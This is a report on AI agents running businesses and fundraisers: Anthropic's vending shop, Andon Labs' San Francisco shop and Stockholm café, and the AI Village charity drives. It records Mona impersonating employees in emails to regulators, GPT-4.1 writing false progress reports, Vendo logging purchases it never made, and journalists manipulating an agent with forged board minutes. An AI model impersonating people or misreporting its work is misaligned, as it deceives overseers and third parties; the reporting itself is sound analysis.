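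After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Whether this trade was worth it depends on how common refunds were to begin with. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20% discount costs the shop $2. A refund costs it $10 if the customer keeps the item, so one refund cancels out the savings from avoiding five discounts. The table starts from 100 discounts and applies Seymour's percentages to shops with different numbers of refunds.

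| Refunds before | Refunds after | Saved on discounts | Lost on extra refunds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | $160 | $100 | +$60 |
| 10 | 30 | $160 | $200 | –$40 |

Some of the extra refunds may have had nothing to do with Seymour. A shop that sells more goods at more sites will have more failed orders, and it should refund them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

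The founders watched Seymour's strictness wear off. Seymour would begin by defending the profit margin, Claudius would say the customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents agreed about everything. Anthropic points out that they ran on the same model, so the manager shared many blind spots with the employee it was supposed to correct. Petersson thinks both were still helpful assistants underneath. As their conversation grew, their own messages made up more of it and news from the shop made up less, and their instructions to be ruthless had less effect.

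Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night. One of these conversations ended in messages about "eternal transcendence" and celebrated a rise in revenue from $0 to $527. The agents' messages could also escalate into panic. Andon Labs describes a manager agent that was waiting for staff to process refunds by hand. After about half an hour without an answer, it was writing in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and creating large numbers of useless notes and tasks. Sonnet had similarly written hundreds of messages about its dead business in some runs of the first simulation. In the shop, a second agent could interrupt, but the agents tended to make each other's language more extreme. Stronger instructions eventually stopped most of the all-night conversations.

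### What made the shop profitable?

Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. The new instructions made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which a checklist preserves what an organisation has learned from its mistakes.

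The checklist is the most convincing explanation because it is clear how it would work. An agent that looks up the cost of a cube before quoting a price will not sell it at a loss by accident, and cubes were the largest cause of the losses in the first phase. The checklist also does not depend on the agent remembering past mistakes.

Anthropic also thinks that Clothius helped by leaving Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. The timing suggests that dividing up the work was not enough on its own. The August report from Andon Labs describes a site where a manager and two other agents had already worked together for months, yet no agent at any site had made a meaningful profit. The arrangement matches the one at Anthropic, and the report quotes the manager talking about building an empire, as Seymour often did. The agents quoted from that site ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so upgrading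 from Sonnet 3.7 hadn't been enough either.

Part of the 80% drop in discounts that followed Seymour's arrival could be due to customers asking for fewer of them. Anthropic says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If they asked a third as often and Claudius gave in just as easily, the number of discounts would still fall by two thirds.

So the model, the tools, the instructions and the customers all changed over the same few months, and Anthropic says it kept adjusting the set-up. No comparison within the shop can separate these causes, but a partial test would be easy to run. Andon Labs could take a few hundred product requests from the first phase and give them to Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, each with and without the checklist. If Sonnet 3.7 quoted sensible prices with the checklist, then most of the improvement in pricing came from the procedure. The test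 would settle the question about the cubes, but it would not cover haggling, because the customers in saved conversations can't respond to a new answer.

### What customers could still talk it into

Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at honest business but was still easy to exploit. Some of the failures came from a mix of enthusiasm and ignorance of the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the engineer paying if it fell. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent objected until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract. Seymour then cancelled the plan.

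An employee once reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it did not know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Seymour, the new manager, nearly lost the job before starting. Claudius held a vote on the manager's name, and one participant claimed that Apple's chief executive had told them all 164,000 Apple employees backed their suggestion, so Claudius added that many votes. Another employee persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be the manager, and it declared a colleague, Mihir, the winner. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control, while Petersson remembers the episode ending with a resignation the next day.

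In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks, and nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel, according to an article by the reporter Joanna Stern republished by To Vima. The journalists talked the first-phase version into cutting every price to zero. They then forged the minutes of a board meeting to get the same result from the second-phase version, which had Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour in charge. The shop gave away almost all its stock, including a live fish, and lost more than $1,000.

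The improved shop at Anthropic may have made a profit only because customers had mostly stopped attacking it. In the newsroom, Claudius ran on the newer model and had a manager watching over it, yet all its prices went to zero again within two weeks. Checking what a product costs doesn't protect an agent from a customer who persuades it not to charge at all.

### Accounts from 2026

By June 2026 the founders described the shop as calmer. Claudius and Seymour were running on the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work sensibly, with Seymour handling new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handling daily requests. Claudius set prices too low less often, so it had less need of a strict manager. The agents could now also buy things on Amazon by using a web browser themselves.

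The agents still got in each other's way. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time, so it reported the purchase just after Seymour's order to stop. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. A shared list of open purchases would probably have prevented the confusion, as an order tracker might have in the first simulation.

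Petersson made a stronger claim that month at a conference for executives, according to Lichtenberg. He said that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted whether people could do much better. The first claim fits badly with earlier reports about the period around autumn 2025, six months after the start. At the end of August, Andon Labs had seen no meaningful profit at any of its machines, and in December Anthropic still described a business with a good deal of human support and some worrying naivety. The second claim may be true, but nobody has published the shop's profits for 2026 or had a person run the same shop for comparison.

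Before the conference, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune editors and reporters try a newer agent called Vendo, which was meant to buy supplies for attendees. Like the Wall Street Journal's staff, they immediately tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff and declared a request official. Vendo rejected it, whereas forged documents had been enough to make everything in the Journal's machine free seven months earlier.

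This is encouraging, but Vendo's trial was easier than Claudius's. Vendo was buying supplies for an event and had no prices for people to bargain down, while the Journal's reporters had three weeks to wear Claudius down. One of them sent more than 140 messages in a single attempt to trick it.

Vendo did much worse at the ordinary part of the job. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson conceded that the agent handles a single task very well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

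## A street shop and a café run by AI agents

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm. Both had to attract strangers, whereas an office vending machine has captive customers, most of whom know they are part of an experiment. Each business has an AI agent as manager, human staff and a landlord. By September the shop had spent more on AI than it had taken from customers, and in November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days.

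### What Luna decided and what people did

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an affluent part of San Francisco, at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided to sell books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

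Luna has several subordinate agents, including one called Wren that answers the phone. Together they can use the bank account, email, accounting software and security cameras. Customers reach them through a telephone handset in the shop, and the staff mostly write to Luna on Slack.

| Task | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the design and opening hours, commissioned a mural | Signed the lease, helped with permits |
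| Stock | Chose and ordered it | Put it on the shelves |
| Prices | Set them | Added price tags, against Luna's instructions |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed, chose and scheduled them | Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay |
| Local artists | Negotiated the terms | A shop employee introduces some of them |
| Major changes | Proposes them | A "board" at Andon Labs approves them |

The first two employees, Felix and Kaia, took instructions from Luna but had contracts with Andon Labs. The company promised that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

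It is hard to verify how much Luna decides without help. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated its decisions from people's. Luna responded with a few examples instead in *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening. Luna said nobody had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance, and that it had asked the board for help when a checkout tool broke.

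An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna had to apologise for promising to phone the reporter back, because it can't make outgoing calls. It also said it might open more shops in other cities, but the founders told Observer they did not want a chain of AI-run shops.

### How much the shop would have to sell

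The most complete accounts come from September. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months the shop had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000 and spent about $26,000 on AI. Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

That is about $6,250 in sales a month, so the shop would have fallen short of its $7,500 rent even if all its stock had been free. Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin (the share of the price left after paying for the goods) in the mid-30s percent. At 35%, every $100 of sales leaves $35 for the rent, so the shop would need about $21,400 in sales a month to cover it.

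The opening hours on the shop's website add up to 56 a week, or about 243 a month. Assuming one person is on duty at $25 an hour, including payroll taxes, wages come to $6,067 a month. The AI bill adds $6,500. The table also shows the sales needed at a margin of 28%, which Luna said it made on tungsten cubes, and at 40%, the top of the range it gave for tea and chocolate.

| Costs to cover | Monthly cost | Sales needed at 28% | At 35% | At 40% |
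|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 | $26,800 | $21,400 | $18,800 |
| Rent and wages | $13,567 | $48,500 | $38,800 | $33,900 |
| Rent, wages and AI | $20,067 | $71,700 | $57,300 | $50,200 |

At the target margin, sales would have to rise about sixfold to cover rent and wages, and about ninefold to pay for the AI as well. At the average price of about $31 an item, a sixfold increase means selling around 41 items a day instead of 7. Tungsten cubes would not cover the shop's costs either. Each one costs the shop $162 and sells for $225, so it would have to sell 120 a month to pay the rent.

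Many new shops lose money in their first few months, and a human might also have struggled to sell gifts at that rent, so the loss alone doesn't prove that Luna is a bad manager. But at the current rate the AI costs $78,000 a year, about what a human shop manager might earn, so Luna doesn't save much on management.

The remaining $62,000 probably makes the business look healthier than it is. The balance fell by $38,000 even though the shop took in $25,000, so it spent about $63,000. The AI bill and four months' rent account for all but $7,000 of that. But at a 35% margin, the products it sold would have cost $16,250 to buy, before any wages, fittings or unsold stock. Either someone is paying at least one large bill from another account, or some of these figures are wrong.

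The shop's lead employee gave a likely explanation in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). He said the companies behind the shop would cover rent and operations for three years, so Luna could learn without pressure to make a profit. (Axios mistakenly describes Andon Labs as part of Anthropic.) Three years' rent comes to $270,000, and Luna's $100,000 would have paid for only the first 13 months.

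### Too many candles

Visitors in April found a shop with odd stock and little to show what it was. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no signs, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes and scents. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes similar problems. SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026) reports that Luna also failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

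Nobody has published the records behind the candle orders, but Luna described a similar mistake to Sherwood News. It kept reordering bottled water without asking whether the shop needed any. After a board member told it to think about that question, it cancelled the order and offered free tap water. If Luna reordered candles the same way, it could have ended up with too many without believing anything false. Candles keep for years, so the mistake mainly ties up cash and shelf space.

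Luna originally planned to have no price tags, so customers would have had to pick up the phone and ask about every product. The staff overruled the plan and labelled the goods, according to Schäfer, though Luna still chose the prices. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, with the publisher's price of $25 still visible under the shop's label. Many of the other products came from Amazon.

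The missing sign may have hurt the shop more than any of this, since people can easily walk past a shop without one. In September Luna still had no permit for the sign or the awning. Felix told Der Spiegel that a human in Luna's place would have finished the job long ago.

Luna did better with local artists and traders, who now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop. Some of this stock is on consignment, so the shop pays the maker only after a piece sells. This protects the shop from the candle problem, because the maker bears the cost of unsold pieces. One artist, Melissa Ayr, filled out forms and negotiated directly with Luna over which pieces to display and on what terms.

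Luna also seems harder to talk into discounts than Claudius was, though the evidence is a single attempt. Axios watched a customer try unsuccessfully to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie and to get the shop to reveal its margins.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna warned the employee and arranged extra training, but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

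*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) gives more background from Andon Labs' account. The employee's lateness sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna once gave the employee permission to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew it, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

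Andon Labs says that the staff handbook disappeared from Luna's memory, but that explains only part of the delay. Luna was already sending warnings about the lateness, and it didn't need a handbook to work out that the shop couldn't sell anything while it was closed. It made a sensible decision once someone asked the right question, as the office agents often did after a reminder, but it hadn't asked that question on its own.

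The company's question was also leading. The wording "find your attendance rules and consider whether this person is a good fit" suggests that the person is not, and language models tend to go along with such hints. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs admitted Luna "needed a nudge". The company could test how much the nudge mattered by asking Luna the same question about an employee who is always on time.

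Luna was slow to act on the employee's lateness, and Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He still worries about later models, because he thinks companies are increasingly training them to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna quickly recommended a possibly underqualified replacement who had missed the first interview, which was odd given that the previous employee had been dismissed for lateness.

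Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, with "a damn near non-entity" for a supervisor. The dismissal had not unsettled him. He was more worried that Luna was failing to run the shop profitably.

### Opening a café in Stockholm

The Swedish café's agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened in mid-April. Andon Labs told it to run the business profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it lacked. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026).

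PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks in order of urgency, including a $13,000 deposit with a deadline. Within days it had advertised for staff and begun arranging interviews. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs. Mona interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, by voice on Zoom and chose him over the applicants with PhDs.

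Mona's orders for supplies were much worse. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Andon Labs describes these purchases in a post quoted at length in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

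Hanna Petersson blames Mona's ordering problems on forgetting, which probably explains why Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours and wasted $106 in delivery fees. Forgetting doesn't explain the mistake with the eggs, because avoiding it required information about the kitchen rather than memory of an earlier order. A person can see what a kitchen lacks by walking in, but Mona has only the information that someone has written down or that it asks for, and nobody lists missing appliances. The canned tomatoes were a different kind of error, since cans prevent spoilage but canned tomatoes make bad sandwiches.

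### What fresh food adds to the test

Over-ordering for a vending machine costs little, because a can of cola that doesn't sell today can sell next week. An agent can therefore keep plenty in stock in case it forgets to reorder. This doesn't work for a café's bread, which soon goes stale, and if the agent forgets an order, there are no sandwiches the next day.

The standard way to decide how much to order is to weigh those two losses. Suppose the fresh ingredients for a sandwich cost 25 kronor and it sells for 75. The café loses 25 kronor on each sandwich it fails to sell, and misses 50 kronor of profit each time it has none left for a customer who wants one. Making one more is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is above 25 divided by 75, or one third. The café should therefore make enough for all its customers on about two days in three, and expect to run out on the rest.

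Most of Mona's sandwich shortages came from poor management, though a well-run café also runs out sometimes. Some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times in the first two weeks, and each time bought expensive emergency supplies from a grocery delivery service.

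One of those deliveries came at 5 a.m. and forced a barista to come in on his day off. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery, possibly the same one, when the driver had no key or door code.

A mistake with fresh food could also make someone ill. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. An agent can't pay a fine or appear in court, so responsibility would probably fall on the company that put it in charge.

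### Permits and identity checks

An agent can buy from a wholesaler without proving who it is, but Swedish public authorities often check applicants' identities with BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to people. Although Mona has no BankID, it could apply for outdoor seating because the police website didn't ask for one. It sketched the seating area without ever having seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. The application eventually succeeded.

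Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS. This is more serious than the eggs because the employees' names were on official correspondence they hadn't written, and the regulators could not know they were dealing with a machine. The vending machine simulations had nothing comparable, since an agent could complete every necessary transaction under its own name.

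Permits also test persistence differently from restocking. An agent restocks every few days, and each delivery prompts it to think about stock. A permit application can sit for weeks without any message, so the agent has to remember to follow up. This may be why Luna's sign permit is unfinished, though the application could also have run into a requirement that only a person can meet.

### From a busy fortnight to fewer than ten sales a day

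The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,659, according to PYMNTS) in its first 14 days. It made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they made up 27% of it, and the café still had to make most of the 300 coffees.

The money still ran down quickly. During a visit in June, the screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000, a drop of 93.8% since mid-March. (In May, AP put the original budget at just over $21,000, while Nextgov/FCW gives about $28,000, so Andon Labs may have added money in between.) Much of the money went on one-off costs, so the June figure is a poor measure of Mona's daily trading. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same budget, it would account for more than 40% of the drop, and landlords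 normally return deposits.

The café's sales have since fallen. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's AI costs match or exceed revenue. Even if customers spent 100 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in only 1,000 kronor a day, less than half the daily average of about 2,290 kronor in the café's first fortnight, excluding the two special deals. A barista's wages for a full day would probably use up that 1,000 kronor.

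Between April and November, the weather got worse, which matters to a café with outdoor tables, and the novelty presumably wore off. Andon Labs also replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that the old Mona was relaxed and flexible, while the new one counts supplies down to the box and asks why a table did not order cinnamon buns.

On the day of that visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. Closer supervision of the baristas had not yet fixed the manager's own mistakes. GPT-5.5 may still run the café better than Gemini would have in November, but with only one café, Andon Labs can't try both models on the same day.

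### Is the publicity bringing in the customers?

Critics attribute whatever sales these businesses make to people coming to see the AI. Barmann calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that reporting on it serves the company's interests. Some evidence from the shop supports his view. Its website advertises its coverage in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News, and the lead employee told Axios, "We're not pushing sales."

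Luna conceded much of this in its post. It agreed that curiosity about the AI brought in some customers, but argued that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease because it "brings people in once". Luna said the shop would need good products and service to bring them back. As evidence of progress, it cited growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club.

The argument is right about what would have to happen, but 13 days of growing revenue is no evidence that it was happening, because a burst of press coverage would produce the same growth. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, and Andon Labs could probably estimate them from card payments without identifying anyone. The café's decline fits the critics' explanation, but regulars may also stop coming if they keep finding no sandwiches, and the cause would then be Mona's poor management rather than fading novelty.

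If the critics are right that publicity raised Andon Market's sales, the results look worse for the agents. The shop got a front-page story in The New York Times soon after it opened, which few gift shops do, and its sales still didn't cover its rent. An identical shop without the publicity would probably have sold even less. The objection would be much more damaging if the shop had made a profit, because publicity could then explain the profit.

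The loss may be money well spent for Andon Labs, because the company sells its expertise in running agents and a few months of rent is a modest price for international press coverage. The founders, however, told Observer that they believe AI-run businesses are coming regardless, and that they would rather run one first and monitor every interaction. Both motives can be real. The company published the dismissal in detail, including the embarrassing fact that it had to prompt Luna, and it shows the shop's poor finances to anyone who walks in. A pure advertisement would probably have left those details out, though unflattering stories about AI bosses also attract attention.

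Willison objects that, whatever the motive, the experiment involved people who never agreed to take part. The baristas knew who the manager was when they took the job, but the police officer who reviewed Mona's sketch hadn't agreed to be in an experiment, nor had the suppliers who received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to correct an order. Willison argues that a person should check any outgoing action that affects other people.

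That would have stopped the sketch and the emails in the employees' names. It would also change what the experiment measures, because an agent is no longer running the business alone if a person checks all its letters. Andon Labs could check only letters to public authorities and corrections of Mona's own mistakes, and leave ordinary orders, such as eggs, unsupervised.

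## Charity fundraising by the AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tries to help people understand current AI, has twice told the agents in its AI Village to raise money for good causes. They raised $1,984 in spring 2025 and only $510 a year later, even though the agents then ran on newer and more capable models. Between the two drives, four agents competed to sell merchandise online, which allows a rough comparison of fundraising with selling.

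### Computers, a chat room and an audience

The agents in the Village operate their computers by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. Each has an internet connection and a Google account. Anyone can watch their screens and shared chat on AI Digest's website.

An agent's long-term memory consists of notes it writes itself. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, after 40 actions the program prompts an agent to write down what to remember, then starts a new session with only those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them, and sometimes loses important facts. For example, an agent may leave out that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

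The 2025 version was simpler but also relied on notes. Staff gave the agents their goal in a single chat message and did not repeat it in their instructions. Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* that the agents kept to the goal for the full 30 days. This is some evidence of long-term coherence, although four agents discussing a fundraiser in the same chat will keep reminding each other of it.

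People could help much more in the first drive than in the second:

| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | Could write in the agents' chat | Could not write in the chat, but could reach agents by email or on other sites |
| Staff | Restored lost logins, told agents to stop writing documents | Corrected a false belief, fixed a tool, asked for more creativity |
| Contact with strangers | Agents wrote to people without asking first | Agents needed approval for each unsolicited message |

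### The first drive

The drive began on 2 April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. During the drive, AI Digest replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, o1 with o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping the number of agents at four.

The agents began by researching charities, which o1 compared in a spreadsheet. They chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children, and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. The page had raised $300 after about a week, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*. The agents later added Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive drugs during the malaria season. The final figures come from *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal that the agents posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 May.

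| Charity | Raised | Supporters | Average gift | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | $1,481 | 17 | $87 | 42% of $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | $503 | 9 | $56 | 14% of $3,500 |
| Both | $1,984 | 26 | $76 | 28% of $7,000 |

The Village ran four agents for about two hours a day for 30 days. That is about 60 hours, or 240 agent-hours, so the drive raised about $8.27 per agent-hour. AI Digest gives 66 hours in its timeline, which lowers the figure to about $7.52.

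Both figures are before costs. Computing and infrastructure cost about $3,700 a month, so the 38 days from the start of the fundraising to its end would have cost roughly $4,700, more than twice what the agents raised. That estimate excludes staff time and the hours viewers spent getting agents unstuck. AI Digest never intended the Village to be a cheap way to raise money, but a charity considering copying it would have to account for all of this.

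The rate per agent-hour may understate a good agent's performance, because it includes the hours of agents that contributed almost nothing. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that AI Digest has since given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. If one agent could have raised the same $1,984 in 60 hours, the rate would have been $33 an hour.

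### Who did the work

That agent would probably have been Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It set up the first donation page, opened a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tekofsky credits it with raising most of the money. But it was also the only agent present from start to finish, and the addresses of both donation pages contain the name Claude Sonnet. It is impossible to tell from the totals on those pages which agent persuaded which donor.

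The other agents achieved much less, as Tekofsky describes:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same things as its successor and failed at many of them, including setting up a donation page.
- o1 took on Reddit, where it tried to earn enough standing from comments to post its own appeals. Reddit suspended it for being a bot.
- GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and nobody worked out why.
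- GPT-4.1 wrote false reports about what the other agents were doing and abandoned tasks it had taken on. Staff eventually asked it to go to sleep.
- o3 made images for the campaign.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro found a way to share a banner image through the file-sharing site LimeWire, after all the agents had repeatedly failed to share files.

Every agent had trouble using websites. They often missed the buttons they were trying to click, and the Claude models refused to tick boxes declaring "I am not a robot". The agents also thought they were all using the same computer until day 35, when they found out that each had its own.

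The agents spent a lot of time on Google Docs, progress trackers and reports. Binksmith pointed out that they could write to each other in the chat, so they agreed to ban Google Docs. They then began writing documents in LibreOffice, a program on their own computers, which was worse because they couldn't open each other's files. Binksmith thinks the agents were imitating human professionals.

An agent running a vending machine has more guidance than one raising money for charity. It gets a sales list every morning and can tell from an empty slot what to do next. A fundraising agent gets no such list, so it can write progress reports all day without finding out that no money has come in.

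Some of the work that did reach the public contained mistakes. Sonnet tried to thank donors by email to encourage them to give again, but it had no addresses, so it made one up. A person had to explain why that didn't work. The final appeal listed the cost of vitamin A as about $1 per child per year but claimed that $100 would protect about 67 children, when at that cost it would protect about 100. The agent seems to have divided by $1.50, the price it gave for a course of malaria treatment.

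### Selling instead of asking

From late June to mid-July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from their own online merchandise shops. They mainly used Printful, which prints items such as T-shirts and stickers after a customer orders them, so the agents needed no stock and could not end up with too much of it, as Luna did with candles. Staff checked the accounts at the end and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

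| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34% |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 21% |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 | 26% |

The contest lasted 31 hours, or 124 agent-hours. Customers paid about $7.90 per agent-hour, almost the same as the $7.52 that donors gave, according to the same timeline. But the costs of the goods and orders took about three quarters of the revenue, leaving a profit of $2.06 per agent-hour. For an agent with a small group of fans, asking for donations therefore raised about three and a half times as much per hour as the profit from selling them T-shirts. The comparison is rough because some of the models had changed and the agents were now competing.

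At first, viewers could still write in the chat, and some invented market news about a boom in squirrel merchandise and government subsidies for Japanese bears. The agents took it seriously. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that it dropped a design of a flowering neural network and drew a bear instead. AI Digest then closed the chat to viewers to see how the agents would do without advice.

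Gemini also reported one software fault after another. Its editors note that most were its own misclicks. It had recorded the supposed faults in its memory, so it took each new misclick for another fault. Tekofsky wonders whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit, but the Village can't test this because it runs only one copy of most models.

Three of the four agents didn't know how much they had sold. Opus thought it had far more than its 24 orders, o3 thought it had none, and Gemini was surprised to learn it had four. An agent that doesn't know its sales can't tell which designs or prices are working. The mistakes also got into the Village's records. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a history written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, credits Opus with 40 orders and reports that Gemini never listed a product. AI Digest warns that such summaries may contain errors,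 so the staff's count is the better source.

### The anniversary drive

In April 2026 the agents marked the Village's first anniversary with a drive for Doctors Without Borders, which provides medical care in wars, epidemics and disasters. Their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026), set a goal of $5,000. An agent's post about the drive, *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro), put the number of agents at 12. However, the Village had split into two chat rooms, and the agents in one of them spent much of the drive on a role-playing game, so a figure for dollars raised per agent-hour would mean little.

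The agents set out to beat the first drive's total, but they mistook the $232 shown on one agent's page for that total. When donations reached $235, they declared victory in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* (gemini-3-1-pro). Binksmith corrected them in mid-April, when they had raised about $300. An updated appeal, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), gave the right figure of $1,984.

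AI Digest had published that total on its website a year earlier, so a quick search would probably have found it. The agents made the mistake even though a dozen of them shared a chat. Agents in the vending simulation also acted on false beliefs they could easily have checked, but the evidence soon contradicted them. Here the false record made the drive look like a success, so the agents had less reason to check it.

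After the correction, the agents made a 29-page campaign website, two videos, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies, according to another AI Digest summary written by a Claude model. They also wrote a poem that readers could unlock once donations reached $500. The drive raised $510 from 17 donors. The donation page still showed $505 in mid-June, and the other $5 may have come through the charity's own site, which the agents had also advertised.

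One viewer helped throughout the drive. This person told GPT-5.4 it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. The viewer also noticed broken links in the video descriptions, suggested making a game, and complained that a page of automatic thank-you letters felt like lying because the agents hadn't written them personally. The agents fixed such problems quickly once someone mentioned them. Closing the chat had made it harder for people to help, but the drive still depended partly on a person checking the agents' work.

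### Why the newer agents raised less

The number of donors fell by about a third, from 26 to 17, while the average gift fell by about 60%, from $76 to $30. The smaller gifts therefore account for more of the drop. If the 17 donors had given $76 each, the second drive would have raised almost $1,300.

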